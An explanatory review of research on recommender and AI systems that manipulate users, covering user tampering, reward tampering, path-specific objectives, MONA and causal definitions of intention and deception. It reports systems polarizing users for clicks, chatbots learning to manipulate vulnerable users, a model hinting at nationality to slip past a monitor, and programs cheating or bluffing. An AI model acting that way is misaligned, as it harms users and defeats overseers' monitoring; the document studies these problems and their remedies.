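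To test whether the recommender gains by way of her opinion, keep the political post but give the user the mood she would have had after the apolitical one. She now clicks 30% of the time instead of 60%. Because the two figures differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her opinion. In general, a system has this incentive on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is some alternative decision *d* for which

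$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}\right]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U\mid \mathbf{pa}\right]$$

Here *U* is the reward and **pa** is what the system knows when it decides. *X<sub>d</sub>* is the value *X* would have had after decision *d*, and *U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub>* is the reward when *X* takes that value but the system's actual decision stays the same.

The definition excludes by-products. If political posts made the user angry but her anger had no effect on clicks, the recommender would have no incentive on her opinion. The definition also doesn't specify the incentive's direction. Suppose she clicked political posts 50% of the time when calm and 45% when angry. The recommender would still show them, since 45% is more than 40%, and the two sides of the formula would still differ. But her anger would now reduce clicks, so the recommender would get more clicks if it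 could keep her calm.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if some path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the reward, so an analyst can check for the incentive without any numbers. Earlier, looser definitions counted anything the system would benefit from setting if it could. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, by that test, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately.

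"Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one set of numbers consistent with the diagram. If the user clicked political posts just as often when calm as when angry, an analyst might still draw the arrow from opinion to clicks, but the incentive would be gone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore warns that a diagram can rule out such a goal but can't establish that one exists. A diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is.

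### A recommender that cannot see opinions

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) draw the diagram for a recommender that makes many choices in a row. Its state records the user's behavior, such as how often she clicked on each category of article in the last hour, six hours and day, but not her opinions.

They show why this matters with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. A correct diagram must therefore include a hidden variable θ for whatever the record misses about a user's interests. It must also include an arrow from θ to the next record, because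 interests affect clicks, and an arrow from each recommendation to the next θ, because what people read can change their interests.

If *A<sub>t</sub>* is the recommendation at step *t*, *S<sub>t</sub>* the record and *R<sub>t</sub>* the reward for that recommendation, the recommender can earn reward by two kinds of path:

$$A_t\to S_{t+1}\to R_t \qquad\qquad A_t\to\theta_{t+1}\to S_{t+2}\to R_{t+1}$$

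A recommender system's choices can affect a user's clicks through two causal paths. On the intended path, the system shows her something she wants to click on. The other path goes through her opinions, and it remains when the platform also rewards the system for the time she spends reading.

Because the second path reaches only later rewards, a recommender with a discount factor of 0 has no incentive on θ in this diagram. *MONA* (2025) proves in general that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on every later state, while one trained on immediate reward and an overseer's approval does not. In the one-post example, however, the user's mood changes before she clicks, so even a system that optimizes only for that click has the incentive. Whether a short-sighted recommender passes the test therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides time into steps.

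Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the system has an instrumental goal to affect θ at some step, meaning that it can affect θ and that doing so raises its expected reward. The arrows in the causal diagram alone do not establish both conditions. Even when tampering is learnable, the recommender may never learn to do it.

A recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if, in at least one state, its policy π recommends something different from π′, the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition concerns behavior, so an auditor with a good enough simulation could apply it without inspecting the system's internals. But like the incentive itself, it does not specify a direction, so it also covers a system that shows fewer sensational posts because it has learned that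 they put people off a subject.

### Tampering with the reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study a related problem in which a program changes how it is scored. In one example, a program moving around a grid should collect diamonds, but its scoring rule initially rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. Visiting the user's square corrects the rule, while other squares let the program change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. It scores highest by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything. The researchers suggest that social media algorithms would already be tampering with their reward if, as some people suspect, the algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes.

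Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree with this classification. The recommender's reward function gives one point for a click both before and after the user changes. Only her likelihood of clicking changes, and that is part of how the world responds to the recommender's actions. They therefore call this "transition tampering", after the transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state.

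The distinction affects which remedies work. One remedy for reward tampering is to make the program judge future outcomes by its current scoring rule, so that it gains nothing by changing the rule. A recommender's rule never changes, so this remedy does not stop it from gaining by changing the user. Another remedy, direct learning, treats the user's true wishes as fixed but unknown and her feedback as evidence about them. A third scores outcomes by the rule that would have resulted if the program had followed some harmless policy.

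The safety proofs for the second and third remedies, and for one version of the first, assume that the hidden quantity the program is learning about doesn't help predict what the world will do next. This assumption fails for recommenders, because a user's opinions largely determine whether she clicks, and her clicks make up the next state. Removing clicks from the record would restore the assumption but leave the system with nothing to learn from. The proofs also assume that the program's actions can't change the hidden quantity, but a user's opinions change in response to what she reads.

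In the remaining version of the first remedy, the program chooses as if its current scoring rule would stay in force. Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans think the remedy could carry over to a platform that did this, but they object that a user who became interested in politics on her own would keep getting a feed meant for her old tastes.

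Their argument shows that most of the proofs do not transfer, but the remedies could still help in practice. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' penalty resembles the third remedy, with random recommendations as the harmless policy. In their simulation, it reduced the shift in users' tastes.

How to classify user tampering depends on why the platform wants clicks. If it wants them for their own sake, Kasirzadeh and Evans are right that the user is part of the environment. If it counts clicks as evidence that an article was useful, a system that gets people to click on useless articles has corrupted the measurement. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also treat that as a form of reward tampering, in which the system changes the relationship between what the reward function observes and what it is supposed to track.

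### The simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a learning algorithm would find and use the causal path through users' opinions. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The five types of user differ in their initial probability of clicking on a post from each source.

| User | Left | Centrist | Right |
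|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on later left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Left-wing posts have the same effect on right-wing users, and the centrist user's chances of clicking never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

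The recommender gets one point per click and has a discount factor of 0.999, so later clicks count almost fully. It sees only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked. It learns by Q-learning. After each step the algorithm moves *Q(s, a)*, its estimate of the total reward to expect after choosing *a* in state *s*, towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where *r* is the reward it just received and *s′* is the new state. If left-wing posts earn more clicks from people who have seen many right-wing ones, the estimates for those later states rise, and the updates gradually pass the gain back to the decision to show a right-wing post. The algorithm needs no concept of an opinion to do this. Whether it intends the change is a separate question.

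After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the policy for 10,000 episodes with each kind of user. With the two left-wing users, the policy followed a three-stage strategy. During roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist posts, and the responses indicated what kind of user was present. During the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on. With right-wing users, it followed the same strategy with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom the policy could not change, mainly got posts that matched her initial preferences. The strategy also appeared with four kinds of user that the policy was not trained on.

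Kasirzadeh and Evans do not report training the comparison policy π′ from their own definition, but the second stage is hard to explain except as user tampering. Once the system has inferred that a user is on the strong left, a right-wing post earns 0.1 clicks on average instead of 0.4 and provides no useful information. Without the polarizing effect, showing a series of these posts would only reduce clicks.

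Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy's rewards with those of two simpler recommenders. One chose posts at random throughout, which would earn about 6 clicks from the strong-left user before counting any polarization. The other, which resembled a bandit algorithm, chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck to the source with the highest click rate so far. It earned similar totals to the learned policy. They find this worrying because training settled on the tampering policy every time they repeated it, even though a policy without deliberate tampering did about as well. The similar totals also suggest that tampering may have gained the recommender little, but this isn't conclusive because the bandit-like recommender shows a left-wing user about three right-wing posts during its random phase and so polarizes her slightly too.

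They chose Q-learning with a table of estimates rather than a neural network because the table version provably converges to the best policy. That guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires the state to contain everything that helps predict what happens next, and the example of Alice and Bob shows that the state leaves some of this out. The repeated training runs are better evidence that the result is not a fluke.

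The simulation also shows that their second definition is too strict if taken literally. The six counts can form about 1.6 million different states before the last recommendation. A difference in any one of these states makes a policy exploitative, and two training runs in the same world would very probably differ somewhere, even if only in states that rarely occur. A usable version would have to measure how often the policies differ, or how much the difference changes the user.

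### What the result depends on

The polarization factor matters most, and the paper specifies only that its average exceeds 1. Suppose the system knows from the start that a user is on the strong left, and that each right-wing post multiplies her click rate by a constant *p*. If it shows *n* right-wing posts and then only left-wing ones, it expects

$$0.1\,n+(30-n)\,\min(0.4\,p^{\,n},\,0.75)$$

clicks. Showing only left-wing posts brings 12. At *p* = 1.02 the system can't improve on that. At *p* = 1.05 it does best with 12 right-wing posts, for about 14 clicks, and at *p* = 1.10 with 7, for about 18.

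The first right-wing post loses 0.3 clicks immediately and increases total clicks only if it raises the click rate for the 29 remaining posts by more than about 2.6%. In an episode of 10 posts, the rise would have to exceed 8%. So a small effect is enough for tampering to increase total clicks if the system plans far enough ahead and the effect lasts. In the simulation, the effect never fades, users can't leave however many posts they dislike, and no outside events change their views.

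The model separately assumes that polarized people click more. Evidence that someone's views have become more extreme does not show that she will click on more articles from her own side. The direction of the effect is also an assumption. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' recommender would change a user's tastes by showing her the kind of content it is steering her toward, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender shows her content she will react against. Both systems have the same incentive, but which content this leads them to show depends on the psychology the modelers chose. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarization greatly simplified, and say that it shows tampering *can* happen but reveals less about how it would look on a real platform.

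### The mathematics tutor

Carroll and colleagues' tutoring system, which chooses the order of mathematics exercises, also fits both definitions. Let θ be what the student understands, and let the reward be the number of correct answers. The tutor can raise its reward by changing θ, so tampering is learnable. Suppose that a student gets 90% of easy exercises right and 30% of hard ones, and that practice on hard ones improves her. If practice taught nothing, training would produce a tutor that sets only easy exercises. Because practice does improve her, the trained tutor sets hard ones first, so it also exploits tampering. Its strategy has the same three stages: it estimates what the student knows, sets exercises that she mostly gets wrong, and later earns its reward from exercises that she now gets right.

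The formalism was not meant to single out bad influence. Carey and colleagues introduced their version of the control incentive with the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. She has an unobjectionable incentive to influence attendance, because it affects students' test results.

Strictly, Kasirzadeh and Evans's definitions apply only to media recommenders, so they don't cover the tutor. But they would cover a video feed that turned a viewer into a chess enthusiast, and the same problem would arise. Kasirzadeh and Evans separate good influence from bad by specifying which nodes the designers want the system to influence, which can't be determined from the diagram alone. A recommender's designers want it to influence the records of clicks but not the user's opinions, while a tutor's designers want it to change the hidden variable.

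A more detailed diagram with separate nodes for what a person knows and what she likes might help. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so their θ covers both. But Carroll and colleagues note that the boundary between beliefs and preferences is hard to draw, and that an AI system may not represent the world in these categories. The tutor example illustrates the first difficulty, since a student who gets better at mathematics may come to like it.

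Carroll and colleagues suggest that consent may matter, because a person can ask a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics. Consent distinguishes the tutor from the polarizing feed, which nobody asked to make them more extreme. It is less helpful when a person agrees to the goal but not the method, for instance if the tutor keeps her practicing by making her feel guilty. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) instead describes 1,035 people's conversations with AI agents and varies whether an agent's hidden incentive is harmful or prosocial, which separates having an incentive from having a bad one.

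### Whether systems act on the incentive

A causal diagram shows what behavior would increase a system's reward, but the system may not behave that way. Carroll and colleagues note that an incentive isn't necessary for manipulation either, since a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that an incentive affects behavior only if it enters the agent's decision problem, and proposes measuring whether it does.

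*Instrumental Choices* (2026) runs a similar test on AI agents, though not about influencing users. It gives an agent the same permitted shortcut in two versions, one where the shortcut helps with the task and one where it doesn't. If the agent takes the shortcut more often when it helps, its usefulness is driving the behavior. Like the comparison with π′, this test changes whether an act benefits the system and observes what the system does. It is easier to run because it needs no retraining.

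The closest later test of user tampering is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in which Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language model chatbots on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive ways of getting approval. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to pick them out and behaved appropriately with the rest. Similarly, the simulated recommender polarized the partisans and left the centrist alone. In both cases, an audit of only the users the system could not influence would have found nothing wrong.

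How far ahead real recommenders plan is an open question. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that platforms including Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning. *RecoMind* (2025) reports growing interest in using it for long-term recommendation, but calls the move from existing industrial systems costly and risky, and itself optimizes satisfaction within a single session. The simulation's horizon of thirty posts could easily fit into one session, so it is realistic even for such a system. It is less clear that people's politics change in that time.

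Researchers are also building simulated users to train recommenders on. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) checks that its simulated user responds to changes in her history, such as five-star ratings changed to one-star, and compares recommenders by their total reward over ten turns. An auditor could use a similar simulator to apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition, by training one recommender on the original simulated user and another on a copy whose tastes recommendations cannot change.

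## Objectives that ignore the route through the user's mind

A simulated user whose tastes cannot change would be useful for training as well as for auditing. A recommender trained only on such users would never learn to increase its reward by changing anyone's tastes. Once deployed, it would still affect real people, but it would have no incentive to push them in any particular direction. Carroll and colleagues instead propose a penalty that gives the recommender an incentive to keep people near a reference point.

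### Incentives that a training method hides

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define auto-induced distributional shift as any change that a learning program causes in its own input data. A news site can cause one by making its readers more interested in what it shows them, or by driving some readers away and keeping others. The shift can also be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes.

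Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a program would not learn the rewarded behavior more often than by chance, no matter how long it trained. The incentive to change users should be hidden from a recommender that trains only on the current click. They tested whether it stays hidden when engineers add a second layer of training on top.

In one test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point, so a program that always cooperates averages 0 per round and one that always defects averages −0.5. Programs trained only on the current reward learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies learn in parallel and, at intervals, copies of the best-scoring fifth replace the worst-scoring fifth. Large populations often learned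 to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged. Earlier cooperation raised a copy's score when the scores were compared, so selection favored copies that had cooperated. A company that keeps the best-earning versions of its feed selects in the same way.

The remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the game after every round. A cooperator still loses its half point, but the next program to arrive gets the benefit. In most settings, this reduced cooperation to about the level seen without selection. With only ten programs and selection after every round, the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

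Context swapping failed in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In the simulation, seeing an article always raises a reader's interest in that type, and readers who like what they see visit more often. Selecting among 20 recommenders for accuracy made readers' interests drift faster and further, and the audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Swapping did not noticeably slow either change. The recommenders' audiences start out identical but soon diverge, so what suits one no longer suits the next. Each recommender also returns to the same audience after a fixed number of steps, which weakens its incentive to invest in those readers but does not remove it.

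### Holding the user's opinion at its natural value

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the incentive to change the user's opinions by changing how the system's later reward is calculated. Suppose a recommender shows one article now and another later. Article A gets a click with probability 0.5 and changes nothing, so the next click also has probability 0.5. Article B gets a click with probability only 0.3, but it changes the reader's opinions so that the next click has probability 0.8. Ordinary training would teach the system to show B first, because B brings 1.1 expected clicks and A brings 1.0.

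If the recommender instead calculates the probability of the second click from the opinions she would have had without B, that probability is 0.5 whichever article she reads first. A then scores 1.0 and B scores 0.8, so the recommender shows A.

The method gives the same result here as counting only the current click, but it doesn't make a system short-sighted in general. Article C, for example, is a quiz about the reader's interests. It gets a click with probability 0.4 and doesn't change her opinions, but her answers help the recommender choose better, which raises the probability of the next click to 0.65.

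| First article | Click now | Next click | Ordinary total | Next click, opinions held | Total, opinions held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 1.05 |

A recommender that counts only the current click shows A, one with ordinary two-step training shows B, and one trained on the new objective shows C. The new objective still rewards planning, as long as the benefit doesn't come through the reader's opinions.

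In general, Farquhar and colleagues split the state of the world into a protected part *Z*, here the reader's opinions, and the rest, *S*, such as the record of her clicks. The score of an action *a* is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right]$$

This is the reward *U* expected if the system takes action *a* and then follows its policy π, while *Z* takes the values it would have had after some default action *ā*. It is called a path-specific objective because it counts only effects that travel along chosen paths in the causal diagram. When the arrows into *Z* from the system's actions and from *S* are cut, the system has no instrumental control incentive on *Z*.

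The designer can set the natural distribution of *Z*, meaning the values it takes under the default, in three ways. The most principled is to simulate how the reader would change under a policy the designer trusts, such as random recommendations. The designer can also assume a rule for how opinions usually develop, or hold opinions fixed at a measured value. In all three cases, the natural value must not depend on the action being scored or on anything that action affects, or the incentive to influence *Z* returns.

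Experiments on real users generally can't measure this score. Suppose a reader's click record affects her later clicks directly, because the recommender uses it to choose articles, and indirectly, because reading the articles she clicked changed her opinions. Scoring B requires combining the direct effect of the record she would have after B with the opinions she would have formed after the default article, when her record would have been different. No reader has both, so Farquhar and colleagues need a simulated user or further assumptions about how the causes combine.

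### When unintended influence is harmless

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a correct reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs may qualify, because there may be no defensible ranking of them or designers may not trust themselves to write one. In other cases the law may forbid deliberate influence, for example when a trading program could profit by moving a market price.

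Removing the incentive to control a delicate state is safe only if the state is stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily for someone who presses the right places, but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. They know of no way to prove that a state is stable, though a single natural behavior with bad results would show that it isn't.

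The method depends heavily on this condition because the objective leaves out harmful side effects as well as profitable ones. If article A also convinced one reader in a hundred that a safe vaccine was dangerous, its score would still be 1.0. Training this way gives a system no incentive either to cause or to avoid that harm. Krueger and colleagues think this indifference is often better than an incentive to preserve people's preferences, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet good arguments.

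Checking for stability also requires a judgment about which changes in users are harmful, and the designers adopted the method because they could not write such a judgment down. For instance, someone has to decide which changes of opinion are harms to tell whether the shift in political views that X's algorithm caused is harmless.

### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought it acceptable for a service to try to win loyalty by being good. The recommenders still learned from current clicks. The only change was that they were selected by how well each would have done if readers' interests had kept their natural values. All three ways of setting those values reduced how far interests had drifted by the end of training,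 with little loss of accuracy. Loyalty changed about as much as it had under the original selection method.

The drift did not stop, however. Even a random recommender caused some, because people in this simulation always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it repeatedly shows people their favorite topics. Context swapping slowed the drift at first by slowing learning, but eventually produced more of it because the swapped recommenders became more accurate. The simulation is unstable by construction, so these results can't be used to estimate how much real readers would drift, but they show that a recommender can change people a great deal just by predicting them well.

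Ordinary recommenders can create the same loop. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* models a contextual bandit whose recommendations change users' tastes. The bandit treats tastes as fixed, so it keeps fitting its estimates to tastes it helped form.

The bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied shows how strongly such a loop can act on a real platform. A ranking boost for the celebrity videos between 1 and 5 a.m. raised total use by 2.18% during the campaign week and redirected the feed for weeks afterwards, without anyone planning it. But Luo and colleagues think the campaign uncovered existing tastes, so the result is not evidence that feedback changes what people like.

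### Which parts of a mind to protect

Treating all of a person's beliefs as delicate would also rule out useful influence. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) built a game in which one program knows a number and another has to bet on it. The informed program earns points only through the other's bet, and it can sometimes earn more by reporting the wrong number. When the researchers removed the path from its report to the bet, it stopped deceiving, but it also learned nothing because every report scored the same. The mathematics tutor would do little better. If its designers held the student's understanding at its natural value, it would set only easy exercises.

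Someone therefore has to decide which of a person's beliefs and tastes a system may try to change, and Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that the answer depends on people's preferences about their own preferences. It adds that when a recommender keeps learning from its users, it is hard to know whether the system has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. A designer who can't tell these apart can't measure the natural value that the method needs.

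### When the model of the user goes stale

Everitt and colleagues propose using a fixed model of the user's tastes. Farquhar and colleagues show that this amounts to a path-specific objective with a fixed natural value. It is therefore open to Kasirzadeh and Evans's objection that the model goes out of date when the user's tastes change on their own.

Path-specific objectives don't require the designer to treat the user as permanently fixed. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a program tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. Ordinary training teaches the program to push him in, because the short path is worth 10 and the long one 1. If the objective treats the person's position as fixed, pushing him gains nothing and the program takes the long path. But if he falls in for some other reason, the program detects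 that the short path is clear and takes it. Similarly, a recommender that measured a reader's tastes before each decision could respond to a new interest in politics without having an incentive to create one.

Updating the measurements is also risky, because each update includes any side effects the recommender has had since the last one. If the company then keeps the version of its feed that gets the most clicks after the update, it again rewards versions that change people.

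The data used to fit the frozen model can also bring the incentive back. Suppose they include records of people who read article B and then clicked 80% of the time. The model will predict 0.8 for the second click after B, so a recommender trained on its predictions will show B, just as ordinary training would. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes more generally that a model fitted to past clicks, as is common in practice, depends on how people react to recommended content. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict whether the original user would click, excluding changes of opinion caused by earlier posts.

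### Approval in place of later reward

The training method in *MONA* cuts the routes through all later states, so nobody has to specify which parts of the user are delicate. It replaces later reward with the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful an action will be later. The paper describes Everitt and colleagues' predicted-click recommender as a special case that leaves out reward from the real environment. In the two-article example, an editor who thought B worked by alarming people would give it no credit for the second click, so the system would show A.

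The researchers tested this on versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect. The model trained with MONA did not learn to hint at nationality.

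The overseer has to judge the plan rather than its results. When the researchers instead scored each summary by whether a frozen model made the right loan decision from it, the hints returned. An editor who credited article B with the 0.8 clicks that followed would likewise make it the better choice again. MONA also leaves the system an incentive to mislead the overseer, and it can't prevent manipulation that is rewarded within a single step, such as telling a user what she wants to hear. Its developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because it can reduce performance and they thought better monitoring should come first.

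Experiments with less reliable overseers have been small so far. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used a game from the original *MONA* paper in which a program should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the data released with that paper, the program cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After training with exact approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with approval from a trained classifier. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have learned enough to cheat. Heath lists content recommendation among the settings to try next, and expects the main difficulty there to be getting an approval signal that reflects what users value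 instead of what engages them.

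## Intention and deception defined in causal games

A system can have an incentive to change someone without ever acting on it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a notion of intent could help identify systems that reliably act on such incentives. Software has no obvious mental states to inspect, so causal definitions of intention depend on how a system would behave if the outcome it seems to pursue were going to happen anyway.

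### Intending an outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a rough idea. Someone intends an outcome of her action if she would not have acted that way had the action made no difference to the outcome. Their formal version compares the action *a* with a reference set of alternatives, REF(*a*). Take some variables *O* and give them the values *o<sub>a</sub>* that they would have after *a*. If an alternative is now at least as good as *a*, then affecting *O* was the reason for choosing *a*:

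$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_{a}\right]\ \le\ \max_{a'\in \mathrm{REF}(a)}\ \mathbb{E}\left[u_{a',\;O\leftarrow o_a}\right]$$

Here *u* is the agent's utility, and the averages use the agent's own beliefs. The set *O* must also be minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it satisfies the inequality. This condition excludes side effects.

The recommender shows article B instead of A because B changes the reader's opinions, which makes a later click more likely. If her opinions were going to change in the same way whichever article she read, A would bring 1.3 clicks in total and B still only 1.1, so the recommender would have no reason to show B. So when it does show B, it intends to change her opinions.

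The test's result is more troubling for the political post that gets clicks by making the user angry. If she were going to be angry anyway, this post would still get more clicks than the apolitical one, 60% to 40%. So by the formula, the recommender doesn't intend to make her angry, even though it would drop the post if the post left her calm. The formula and the rough idea give different results because "makes no difference to her mood" can mean either that she is angry regardless or that she stays calm regardless, and the formula uses the first reading. An auditor who relied on the formula would clear a feed that depends on anger for its clicks.

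What an agent intends also depends on the reference set of alternative actions. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both the money and the effect on her, because getting only one of them without working would be worth less to him than taking the job. Compared with a job at the same pay that would please his parents, he intends only to impress her. A recommender's intentions likewise depend on what else one assumes it might have shown.

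Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intending a particular result, which must be the best result the agent considers possible. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object with the example of a feed that maximizes viewing time. The best result for the feed is that a user falls asleep with the app running, which the feed cannot bring about. Under the older definition, that is the only case in which the feed intends her to watch. Ward and colleagues instead hold the outcome fixed only in the circumstances where the agent's choice made a difference, so the feed intends her to watch when she is awake.

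### The weak defender's bluff

Deception involves at least two parties, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends causal influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and payoffs. Its structural causal games represent chance with background variables outside anyone's control. A full set of values for these variables is called a setting. The setting and the agents' policies together determine everything that happens, so an analyst can ask what an agent would have done had it seen something different.

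*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper by Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, defines deception in these games. Sahbane and colleagues explain the definition with a military bluff. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only he knows which. He can defend or retreat. He gets 2 points if the attacker doesn't attack, and another point if he defends when strong or retreats when weak. The attacker sees the defender's move and then decides whether to attack. He gets 1 point for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone.

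In equilibrium, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. Neither can gain by changing only his own policy. A weak defender who bluffs gets 2 points, while retreating would provoke an attack and leave him with 1. The attacker learns nothing from seeing a defense, since weak and strong defenders both defend. He holds back because that is the right choice 90% of the time.

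A signaler S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes φ, and φ is false.
- S does not believe φ.

Under this behavioral definition, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. When the defender is weak, the attacker holds back, as he would if he had observed that the defender was strong. He would have attacked if he had observed that the defender was weak. He therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong.

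The test for intention uses a reference policy, here the honest one of defending when strong and retreating when weak. If the attacker were certain to hold back, a weak defender would get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for defending, so he would retreat. He therefore bluffs in order to stop the attack. The third condition, that the defender does not believe he is strong, also holds. He defends whatever his strength, so his behavior does not respond to whether he is strong, as the test for belief requires. Oddly, by the same test he does not believe he is weak either, although he has observed that he is.

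The first condition concerns T's decision, and the definition does not require S to have caused the false belief. Suppose a customer wrongly expects rain, and a shop that expects sun sells her an umbrella by offering a discount. The shop intentionally causes the purchase, she would not have bought the umbrella had she known the forecast, and the shop does not share her belief. By the three conditions, the shop deceives her about the weather without having mentioned it. Some philosophers count letting a person keep a false belief as deception, but others would also require that the belief came from S.

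### A victim who makes no mistake

The attacker's reasoning is sound. Even if he knew the defender's policy, his best choice after seeing a defense would be to hold back, because attacking would be right only one time in ten. An error-based test therefore does not flag the bluff. The bluff still leaves him worse off, since he would be right every time if defenders were honest. The defender gains a little, averaging 2.9 points instead of the 2.8 from honest play.

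Alon and colleagues' receiver lost money because it could not model a sender that reasoned as deeply as the one it faced. The attacker, by contrast, has the right model of the game and lacks only one fact, which the defender keeps from him.

The judge in the prosecutor example is in a similar position. When she convicts, she acts as though she had seen proof of guilt, so under the definition she believes that the 30 innocent defendants she convicts are guilty, although she puts the probability at exactly one half. If the reference policy is an investigation that always reveals the truth, the prosecutor meets the other two conditions as well, so by this definition he has deceived her, even though she knew how he had designed the investigation and received an accurate report of its results. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs makes the definition easy to apply, but it also classifies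 as deception cases that many people would call a gamble.

### Training a program not to bluff

Sahbane and colleagues trained programs on the bluff and on their number-betting game. Without a safeguard, the informed program learned to deceive in both. The path-specific objective left the program with nothing to learn in the betting game, but it made the defender in the bluff honest, because the defender still earned a point for doing what suited its strength.

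Their alternative, shielding, applies the definition during training. It starts from a policy known to be honest. Whenever training finds a better-scoring policy, the shield checks the three conditions in every setting, relative to the current policy, and accepts the new policy only if it never deceives. This produced the best honest policy in both games, because the informed program could still help the other player by telling the truth. The experiment is a proof of concept, since each game has a single round, the other player's policy never changes, and checking every setting would soon become impractical in anything larger.

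### Testing language models

Ward and colleagues test a language model for intention by editing the prompt so that an outcome is guaranteed and checking whether the answer changes. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get him to seek help. When GPT-4 was given the goal of making a user say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but not when he said "apple".

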